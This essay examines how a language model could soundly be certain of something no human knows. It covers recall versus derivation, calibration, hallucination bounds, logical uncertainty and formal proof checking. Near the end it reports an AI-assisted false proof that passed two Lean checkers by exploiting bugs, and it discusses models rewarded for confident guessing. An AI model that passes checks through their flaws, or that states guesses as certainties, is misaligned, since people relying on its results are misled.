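# Derived and recalled claims: how a language model could be sure of something no human knows

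## Recalled and derived claims, certainty and novelty

A large language model can produce a true statement by reproducing something from its training text or by working the statement out. The difference matters mainly when the model states something no human knows. Nobody can look the answer up, so whether to believe it depends a good deal on how the model reached it.

No one knows the birthday of a shepherd who died in 1650 and whose birth was never recorded. Almost certainly, no one has worked out the product of two particular random 30-digit numbers either, since there are about 8 × 10⁵⁹ such pairs. A correct answer in either case would be new. But anyone with enough patience can find the product by doing 900 single-digit multiplications and many additions, and a second person who does the same work will get the same digits. The shepherd's birthday can only be guessed, with about a 1 in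 365 chance of being right.

### How a model produces an answer

A model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and a training program adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model. Post-training then refines the base model, partly with selected examples and partly with rewards for good outputs, such as answers that people prefer or solutions to mathematics problems that a program can check. The finished model retains only the training text's effect on the weights, not a searchable file of the text.

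To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random choice, called sampling, means the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

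Each run of the network does a fixed amount of work. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a single run therefore cannot, in general, carry out a procedure whose length depends on the problem. In practice, a model can get around this limit by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer, because each written step becomes input for the next. Kalai and colleagues compare two models asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one.

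Models also depend on written steps to multiply large numbers. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of 3-digit multiplications with no visible working, but even the strongest models fail at 5-digit ones unless they write out the steps. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that one calculation can take 5,000 to 30,000 tokens of working. Commercial systems often use a calculator for large multiplications instead, as Bolton, Tilaye and Day note in *Close enough?* (2026).

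### Two routes to a claim, two kinds of fact

A recalled claim is one that a model states because the claim, or a paraphrase of it, was in its training data. A derived claim is one that was not in the training data and that the model reaches by deduction, calculation, joining records or generalising from data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish memorization (near word-for-word reproduction), comprehension (associations that survive rephrasing) and reasoning (a search through intermediate steps). Recall as defined here includes memorization and much of comprehension, since somebody wrote down the fact that the model paraphrases.

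Whether a claim is recalled or derived depends on the particular model and occasion, not on the sentence. Most models have seen "7 × 8 = 56" so often that they don't need to calculate it. Nwadike and colleagues similarly argue that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, but after ten thousand it may do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

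Larger products are a different matter, and the mistakes models make on them are a clue to the route. Bolton and colleagues gave small models 16,991 multiplications to do without written working. When Qwen3.5-2B went wrong, it missed the correct product by only 1.1% on average, and its wrong tens digits were odd or even in step with the right digit 92.7% of the time, against roughly 44% by chance. A failed lookup would hardly miss in so orderly a way; a flawed calculation might. (Small models from Meta and Google did not show the odd-even pattern, so it is no general signature.)

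Facts also differ in whether rules determine them. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call a fact arbitrary if no rule determines it. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, which someone has to have seen or read about to know. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120523, follows from rules, and a learner who has picked up the rules can settle cases it never met. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to err on systematic facts, though it may still err for other reasons, as when counting the letters in DEEPSEEK. The later paper by Kalai and colleagues defines arbitrary facts more precisely, with the correct answer to each question drawn independently at random from a set of possible answers. If birthdays are arbitrary in this sense, knowing a million other people's birthdays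 doesn't help a model predict a particular person's.

Whether a fact is arbitrary or systematic doesn't settle whether a model recalls or derives it. The multiplication table is systematic, and models recall it. A birthday is arbitrary, but even if no document states it, it may follow from a dated letter and a remark in somebody else's diary. A model can neither recall nor derive an unrecorded fact, which is an empirical fact that neither the training data nor the prompt carries any information about. The shepherd's birthday is an unrecorded fact, and it can be proved that a model can only guess at it.

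### Certain, calibrated, true, known

Model certainty is how strongly a model favours one answer, whether or not that answer is true. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, an estimate of the chance that one given answer is right, from uncertainty, the spread over all the answers the model might give.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and it applies only to many claims taken together. In an example that Kalai and Vempala take from the statistics literature, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast was 30%. Likewise, about 90% of the claims that a calibrated model holds with 90% confidence are true. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but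 useless, and a model can be calibrated without knowing anything about the shepherd if it gives each possible date a probability of 1/365.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count a model as knowing an answer if it gives that answer consistently when asked directly. They then put the same questions to three open models in other wordings, and found that the models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty despite passing the direct test. So a model can know the right answer and still be certain of a wrong one. A model can also be certain of a right answer by luck. Suppose it names 3 March as the shepherd's date of birth every time, and he was in fact born on 3 March. It would have named the same date had he been born in August. A model's certainty about a claim nobody can look up is sound when whatever makes the model certain also makes the claim likely to be true.

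Much of chat models' certainty fails that test. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, before and after post-training. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the error rose from 0.04 to 0.24 after post-training, while accuracy rose from 68% to 73%. They also showed models the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how they asked. That extra confidence is unfounded, because who gives an answer doesn't affect whether it is true.

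### Measuring certainty

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the three main ways researchers measure a model's certainty. One is token probability, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. This works well when the answer is a single letter from A to D, but badly for free text, because different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", split the probability of the same answer.

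Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. One asks the model the same question many times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and uses the largest group's share of the replies as a measure of confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 replies per question. Semantic entropy is a related measure of how widely sampled answers spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to detect errors even on questions whose answers humans might not know, which is the situation here.

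Stated confidence is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. It is the easiest measure to get, but it can be nearly useless. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 mini failed nearly all of 50 problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. It gave a usable confidence figure on only three, and those figures averaged 92%.

A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), which of the two looks better can depend on how one sets up the comparison, even for identical answers. A claim that a model is certain is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

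Derived claims also complicate the use of agreement between samples as a measure of certainty. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models well calibrated by this measure when they answered at once. When the models used a chain of thought on school mathematics problems, their most frequent answer was almost always right but often led by only a weak plurality, so the measure indicated less confidence than their accuracy warranted. Their explanation is that a model cannot foresee its answer to a hard problem before working through it, and their account of how calibration arises in training requires that foresight.

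Any of these measures can be used to detect errors, with low certainty as the warning sign. The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has lower certainty than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a model gives two wrong answers with 40% and 90% certainty, and two right ones with 80% and 95%. In three of the four possible pairs, the wrong answer has the lower certainty, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement each averaged roughly 0.7 to 0.8 on mathematics. The AUROC depends only on the ordering, so a model that was 99% certain of every right answer and 98% certain of every wrong one would score 1 despite being badly overconfident.

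### New to people, or unfamiliar to the model

A claim is human-novel if, as far as anyone can tell, nobody has established it. This depends on what people have established, so a model's surprise is an uncertain guide to it. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, studied the connection by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a model, for over two million papers that appeared just after the training data of five open models ended. Papers on year-end lists of breakthroughs and papers that a panel of 11 scientists had picked out as surprising both had higher perplexity on average.

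These are differences between averages, and in a single case what is unfamiliar to a model can easily differ from what is new to people. The minutes of a village meeting may be unfamiliar to the model but well known in the village, while a new theorem may consist of phrases the model has seen many times. A model can also be certain of something unfamiliar. In the 30-digit multiplication, the digits of the answer have a very low probability before the working and a probability close to 1 after it.

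Certainty and human novelty can thus occur in any combination.

| | Known to people | New to people |
|---|---|---|
| **Model certain** | Albert Einstein's birthday | The product of two random 30-digit numbers, after careful working |
| **Model uncertain** | Adam Kalai's birthday | The shepherd's birthday |

The thesis to be tested is that a model can justifiably be certain of something new only by deriving it. Recalled claims are already on record, and a guess at an unrecorded fact does not justify certainty. The claims a model can derive go beyond trivial arithmetic. Bolton and colleagues mention some of Erdős's conjectures and a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among the research problems that models have recently resolved.

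The word "soundly" matters here because a model can also get into that cell with a confident guess. Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues point out, so training a model to score well on them rewards such guesses. A model might well name 1 January for the shepherd in every sample.

Recall also presents an awkward case for the thesis. If the training data contain an automatic weather station's log that no person has ever read, a model could recall a temperature from it with good reason to be certain, even though no person knows that temperature. The thesis is false as it stands unless it counts an unread record as something people already have.

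Derivation alone does not bring certainty. If a model got each of the 900 single-digit multiplications right 999 times in 1,000, with independent errors, it would get all of them right only about 41% of the time. To be sure of the product, it would need far more reliable steps or some way to check the result.

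## Why a model cannot be sure of a fact nobody recorded

A model can check its answer to a 30-digit multiplication by working through it again or using a calculator. Neither method helps with the shepherd's birthday, because the training text and the question contain no information about the date.

### The information argument

Let X be the shepherd's birthday, and let D be the training data and the prompt, which are all the model has to go on. The mutual information I(X;D) is the number of bits by which D reduces uncertainty about X. With 365 equally likely dates, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits. A dated birth record in D would remove all of it. If the day of his birth made no difference to D, then D removes none of it, and I(X;D) = 0.

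Now let M be the model together with everything it writes. Training computes the weights from D and some random numbers, and sampling computes the answer from the weights, the prompt and more random numbers. The random numbers have nothing to do with the shepherd. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no calculation on D can yield more information about X than D contained, and unrelated random numbers don't change that. So

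I(X;M) ≤ I(X;D) = 0.

Mutual information is never negative, so I(X;M) is zero, and X and M are statistically independent. Whatever the model writes, the probability that the shepherd was born on 3 March stays at its prior value of about 1/365. A calibrated model can't be more confident than that in any date.

Changing how the model guesses doesn't help either. If it names each date d with probability q(d), its chance of being right is the sum of q(d) × 1/365 over all dates. The q(d) add up to 1, so the chance is always 1/365.

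M includes every chain of thought and every repeated sample, so longer reasoning and more samples are subject to the same limit. Agreement between samples can still mislead. A model with a habit of answering 1 January gives the same answer ten times, but is correct for only about one shepherd in 365. Its ten identical answers look like strong evidence of knowledge because random guessing would almost never produce them. If a model picked dates uniformly at random, the chance of at least two of ten samples matching would be about 12%, and the chance of all ten matching would be about 1 in 10²³.

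The prior need not be flat. Births vary a little with the season, and the training data may contain a lot about that. I(X;D) = 0 should then be read as saying that D has no information about this shepherd beyond what holds for people like him, and the prior for each date is its share of births. For some questions, the prior strongly favours one answer. A model can be about 90% confident that he was right-handed and nearly certain that he had two kidneys. Generalising about people in this way is a form of derivation, and it gives certainty only about what he had in common with almost everyone.

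The inequality limits the information a model has, but not what the model can compute from it. For example, two 30-digit numbers in a prompt determine their product, so a model that can't state the product only needs to do more computation.

### The Kalai–Vempala bound

The information argument is about one fact at a time. Kalai and Vempala asked how often a model must go wrong over many. In their setting, each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, the training data consist of n documents drawn independently from some source, and everything in the source is true. The trained model then writes documents without any prompt. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false. They prove that, whatever the training method, with probability at least 1 − δ,

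hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n).

MF, the monofact rate, is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data (monofacts) divided by n. It estimates the missing mass, the chance that the next document from the source states a fact that is not in the training data. Statisticians call it the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who devised it, and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

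A small example shows why this works. Suppose that of ten documents, three report the same wedding, two the same fire and two the same theft, while the other three each report something that no other document mentions. The monofact rate is then 3/10. If we remove each document in turn and check whether its fact appears in the remaining nine, it is missing in three cases out of ten. We would therefore expect an eleventh document to report something new about 30% of the time.

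Mis is the model's miscalibration, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model is calibrated in this sense if, among statements it generates with roughly the same probability, that probability matches their average probability in the source. The number s measures how rare true statements are, with at least eˢ false statements for every true one. The last term allows for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate.

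Suppose a perfectly calibrated model trains on a million documents, half of which state a fact found nowhere else, and there are a billion false statements for every true one. With δ = 0.01, the third term is 0.0000003 and the last is about 0.006. So with 99% probability, at least 49% of the documents the model writes contain a falsehood. If its miscalibration were 0.3 instead of 0, that minimum would fall to 19%.

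Kalai and Vempala first prove that a calibrated model has to give unseen statements about as much total probability as the source does, an amount that the monofact rate estimates. They then assume that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, a condition they call regularity. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, almost all of that probability falls on false ones. They also construct a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate, which shows that the bound can't be improved by much. This model mostly repeats facts from its training data and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random.

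The bound is weak for plain birthdays. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so at δ = 0.01 the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound guarantees little or nothing. It works better for statements with many details, such as who ate what, where and when.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the hallucination rate varies with the monofact rate in very simple models that predict each entry in a list from the entry before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each giving an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose.

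They also made models deliberately overconfident by repeating some of the training examples, in some cases only 5% of them, which cut hallucination by up to 40%. The overconfident models erred less because they put more of their probability on statements from their training data, not because they had learned additional facts.

### Questions, abstentions and the singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to question answering, which is how people mostly use models, and to models that can reply that they don't know. Their proof starts from the task of telling valid answers from random errors in an equal mix of the two. Any model can do this task if we count an answer as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate when it generates answers is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, minus corrections for miscalibration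 and for the number of possible wrong answers. If valid answers look just like errors, as with unseen birthdays, the sorting error rate is one half, and doubling it gives 1, so a calibrated model would get almost every such answer wrong.

They then apply this to arbitrary facts. A question is a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, not counting replies of "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number N of training examples. With probability at least 99%,

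error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − Mis.

Here E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Mis again measures miscalibration, but less strictly, because it compares the model with the source at a single probability threshold.

This version does work for birthdays, because the correction for wrong answers is now 2/364, or about 0.005. A calibrated model trained on 100 million examples with a singleton rate of 20% must err at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient, calibrated learning method exists whose error rate in this example would be at most 20.1%, so the best achievable error rate is close to the singleton rate.

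Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that removing falsehoods from the training data and adding examples of "I don't know" would not be enough to prevent these errors. The theorem already assumes error-free data and allows for any number of abstentions. Errors can remain because a calibrated model imitates its training data, which includes statements of people's birthdays.

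A model that gives up calibration can avoid hallucinating altogether. The earlier paper by Kalai and colleagues describes one that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It can look up some answers and work out others, but it would reply "I don't know" to a question about the shepherd.

### Innovation and the equal-likelihood assumption

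Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model that gives up calibration can say new things without hallucinating. They say a model innovates if it gives nonzero probability to statements outside its training data. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of unseen ones. If truths are rare and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates also hallucinates with probability at least 1 − K/U.

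The proof starts with any unseen statement to which the model gives some probability. At most K of the U unseen statements are true, and each is equally likely to be true, so this one is true with probability at most K/U. If K is a million and U is a trillion, the statement is false with probability at least 99.9999%.

On its own, this conclusion is weak, because a model counts as hallucinating here if it gives a false statement any probability at all. Das and Srivastava therefore also bound the rate of hallucination. In the same example, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. Neither result depends on calibration or on the number of training documents, so more data alone would not stop a model that keeps innovating from hallucinating.

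This framework uses "true" in a special sense, so it does not follow that a model can hardly ever say anything both new and true in the ordinary sense. Under its definitions, a statement is a fact if the source of the training data could have produced it, and a hallucination otherwise. Das and Srivastava give the example of a model trained on text from Wikipedia, which hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia does not contain. Read literally, that would include any new theorem and any correct sum that no Wikipedia article mentions.

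The assumption of equal likelihood matters even more. Suppose the training data state that Ben was born on 3 May and that Anna was born two days after him. Then "Anna was born on 5 May" must be true and "Anna was born on 6 May" must be false, although neither sentence appears in the data. The theorem assumes the two are equally likely. Deriving a fact means finding this kind of difference between unseen statements, so a theorem that assumes there is no difference can't be evidence that derivation fails.

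Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this. They leave arithmetic out of their set of facts, and they note that even the tuna sandwich fact implies another, that the woman has eaten at that restaurant. People who have the same lunch every day are another exception, because a model could learn the habit. To allow for such cases, Kalai and Vempala relax the assumption so that an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. Das and Srivastava show that their guarantee then becomes 1 − rK/U.

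But the guarantee doesn't extend to deduction. The average unseen statement is true with probability at most K/U, so if even one follows with certainty from the training data, r must be at least U/K and the guarantee drops to zero. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) drops the equal-likelihood assumption for the statements it counts as plausible conjectures.

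Das and Srivastava tested their result where its assumptions probably fail. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews, then had a person and four language models judge whether each new text could pass for a review. The share of texts that failed closely tracked the share that were new. But these models chose each word based on at most the previous six, so they could hardly have derived anything. Das and Srivastava consider it unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models.

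The information argument therefore supports the thesis better than either theorem does. It requires no assumption about how likely unseen statements are in general, and it doesn't rule out deriving an answer that the data determine. However, it covers only facts about which the data contain no information.

### Traces

That condition is stricter than it may look, because evidence of a fact can survive even if nobody wrote the fact down. Perhaps nobody saw a solar eclipse that passed over empty ocean in 1650, but astronomers can calculate when it happened from the present orbits of the Earth and Moon. There may even be evidence of the shepherd's birthday. If a neighbour's letter mentions that he was born at lambing time, and lambing lasted about 30 days, then the right date has a probability of 1/30 instead of 1/365. The letter supplies about 3.6 of the missing 8.5 bits.

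In practice, no one can read all of a model's training data to confirm that it contains no trace of a given fact, but the model's accuracy can be evidence that traces exist. If a model were asked for the birthdays of 1,000 living people who have never made them public, and those people checked the answers, guessing would get about three right. If the model got 50 right, its training data would have to contain traces of the dates, even if everyone believed they were private.

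If a model is certain of something that seems to be unrecorded, either the data contain a trace of it or the certainty is unfounded. Without a trace, the model can still be certain, but the inequality implies that its certainty is unrelated to the truth.

Leading models are overconfident enough for this to be a practical concern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, they told the models that declining to answer would get 75% of the credit for a right answer, and a wrong answer would get none. Under that rule, guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. All four models would have scored higher by declining every question. These questions have recorded answers, so the result doesn't show how the models treat unrecorded facts, but there is little reason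 to expect them to guess less when they know less.

### Measurement

The information argument also takes D as fixed. A model connected to a thermometer in a sealed room can find out a temperature that no person knows. If the reading is O, the limit on what the model can know about the temperature becomes I(X;D,O), which can be well above zero. Similarly, when a model can search a library, Das and Srivastava count the library as part of the data available to the model.

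A measurement creates a new record, which the model then reads like any other part of its prompt. The reading is neither recalled nor derived, because the training data didn't contain or imply it. How certain the model can justifiably be depends on the instrument's accuracy. If a thermometer is accurate only to half a degree, for example, the model can't be sure of the tenths.

Only some uses of a tool are measurements in this sense. When a model multiplies two numbers with a calculator, the result counts as derivation, because the numbers already determine their product. The thermometer's reading is a measurement because no calculation could have replaced it.

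A model that can make new observations is an exception, so the thesis has to be restricted to models that observe nothing new. The thesis still covers a great deal, including most facts about the past. A model with a thermometer can read the sealed room's temperature now, but if nobody measured it yesterday, the model can only infer yesterday's temperature from whatever traces it left.

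## New conclusions by deduction and calculation

Nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. The definition of π determines it, so finding it would take no observation, but no known method could compute it even with all the world's computers. Unlike the shepherd's birthday, which is unknown for lack of information, the digit is unknown only for lack of computation.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish empirical from logical uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know. Our uncertainty about its output is empirical if the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, because no amount of thinking will tell us how the coin landed. If we know the input but haven't had time to work out what the program does with it, our uncertainty is logical, and enough thinking will resolve it.

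Logical uncertainty can be very hard to remove, even in a small puzzle. Suppose there are 100 switches and a list of a few hundred conditions, each of which mentions at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition, which computer scientists call 3-SAT. The list fits on a few pages and determines the answer, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

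### Can deduction produce anything new?

An old argument holds that deduction can't produce new conclusions. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill objected that a syllogism such as "All men are mortal, the Duke of Wellington is a man, so the Duke of Wellington is mortal" assumes what it is supposed to prove. Wellington was still alive, and nobody who doubted that he was mortal could be sure that all men are. Mill thought that we really infer the Duke's mortality from the deaths of other people, and that the general statement only records what such evidence entitles us to infer.

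Mill's objection depends on how we come to accept the premise. If it held for all deduction, a model that reasoned from its training text would only be repeating that text in other words. But nobody accepts the rules of multiplication by checking every product. A child can learn the rules without having any opinion about the product of two particular 30-digit numbers.

A later version of the problem doesn't depend on how we learned the premises. In the 1950s, Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel measured the information in a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. A valid conclusion rules out nothing that the premises didn't already rule out, so by this measure it adds no information, and neither does any theorem. Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". He answered it by separating depth information, which reflects everything the premises exclude, from surface information,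 which reflects only the exclusions that reasoning has found so far. In the logic of "all" and "some", a mechanical search will eventually find any hidden contradiction, but no mechanical procedure can always tell whether there is one to find. So there is no general way to know when surface information equals depth information.

Hintikka's answer doesn't cover the switches, though. Their conditions use only "and", "or" and "not", so trying every setting would always give the answer, but it would take 40 trillion years. Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the time a computation takes matters to philosophy, not only whether it is possible. That also seems the better reply to Mill. A conclusion can be new to people who know all the premises because nobody has had the time, or found the shortcut, to reach it.

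Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of ignorance. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Since that is provable, it follows from any premise, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this ideal logical omniscience. I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

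### Confidence in an unfinished calculation

Someone who hasn't computed a digit of π should presumably give each possible value a probability of about 10%. Garrabrant and colleagues looked for a rule that would justify this. They treat the reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Over many days, a theorem prover slowly produces proofs while traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. Each trader is a program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

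Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share a day, and once the theorem prover reaches a proof, every new share brings a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader's gains have no limit, although it never risked more than it spent before the proof. A logical inductor therefore can't keep that price.

The same goes for digits of π. If shares in "the nth digit is a 7" still sold for 30 cents at large n, a trader could sell them and pay out $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. If no quick method can predict the digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities are calibrated, and that a computable one exists for any theorem prover.

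A logical inductor can become nearly certain of theorems long before anyone proves them. If a quick program generates a sequence of true theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs would take vastly longer to find. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, whose colleague Srinivasa Ramanujan often stated results without proof. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust the next one, even if he had no hope of proving it.

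Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from a given set of axioms. The probability a logical inductor assigns to such a statement converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, so more computation alone would never bring certainty about it.

The theory is a standard for judging confidence, but Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it wastes computing power and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Still, a model that is 90% sure of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π fails the standard as clearly as one that is 90% sure of the shepherd's birthday.

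### How errors add up

A model that finishes a calculation may have made a mistake along the way. Suppose a derivation has 50 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 95%. A longer derivation needs more reliable steps to have the same chance of being entirely right.

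| Reliability of each step | 50 steps | 900 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 41% | 0.005% |
| 99.999% | 99.95% | 99.1% | 90% |

The table's figures are for independent mistakes, and real mistakes may well not be independent. A model that misreads a problem may get many steps wrong at once, so for the same accuracy per step, more of its other derivations would be flawless than the table shows. Dependence could also make flawless derivations rarer, but the chance of at least one mistake can't exceed the sum of the chances for each step. For 50 steps at 99.9% accuracy, that sum is 5%, so the table's 95% is already close to the worst case. The table also leaves out corrections, and models that write out their reasoning sometimes notice a mistake and fix it.

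David Hume made a more radical version of this argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section "Of scepticism with regard to reason". He wrote that the rules of mathematics are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes, so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". Nobody would claim to be certain of a long sum in a merchant's accounts. Hume added that our estimate of our own reliability is also fallible, and so is our estimate of how reliable that estimate is. He argued that if each new doubt takes away some confidence, none remains in the end.

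The second half of the argument fails. Doubt about an estimate doesn't have to lower it. If I think my chance of being right is either 98% or 100%, with each equally likely, my overall chance is still 99%. Even if every new doubt lowers the estimate, the total loss can be small. If the doubts are 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on forever, the product 0.99 × 0.999 × 0.9999 × … never falls below 0.988.

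The first half is sound, but Hume himself described the remedy. He observed that mathematicians grow more confident each time they go over a proof, and even more so when colleagues approve it, and that merchants arrange their accounts to expose errors.

A second calculation helps more when two wrong answers are less likely to match. Suppose a model is right 61% of the time, works out the answer twice, and makes independent mistakes. If a wrong answer could be any of a million numbers, two matching answers are wrong less than once in two million times. If the answer is only yes or no, two wrong answers always match, so agreement raises the chance of being right only from 61% to 71%. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

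A different kind of check can take less work than repeating a calculation and catch more errors. To check a product, one can divide each of the two original numbers by 97, multiply the remainders, and see whether the result leaves the same remainder as the product when divided by 97. A random wrong answer passes this test about one time in 97. Adding the same test with 101 and 103 reduces this to about one in a million, and all three tests together take much less work than a second multiplication.

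### What a proof checker certifies

A proof checker does something similar for proofs but examines every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular checker among mathematicians, a person or a model writes the proof as code. One part of Lean expands the code into a fully detailed proof. A small program called the kernel, the only part that has to be trustworthy, then checks that each step follows the rules.

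Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. If each line independently had a 99.9999% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about two in a million, so such a proof would deserve almost no trust without a checker. When a checker is used, the model's reliability affects how many attempts it needs, but hardly affects how far we can trust the attempt that passes.

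The checker itself can have faults. According to the Collatz conjecture, repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that was accepted by both Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independently written checker. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the invalid proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues posted a fix an hour after someone reported the kernel bug.

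Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned whether second checkers were worth having, because he knew of no case where one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura partly answered him by reporting that OpenAI had used an AI specialised in security to search for other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught every one the AI found. However, this was a deliberate search, and no false theorem had slipped through because of these bugs.

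Lean has since gained a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it is consistent. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close human supervision. Some doubt remains, because the proof was checked by the official kernel and assumes that a certain form of set theory is consistent, and a compiler bug could still cause errors. Hume's regress applies here too, though the doubts get smaller at each stage. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that mathematicians turned to con-leche when an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026.

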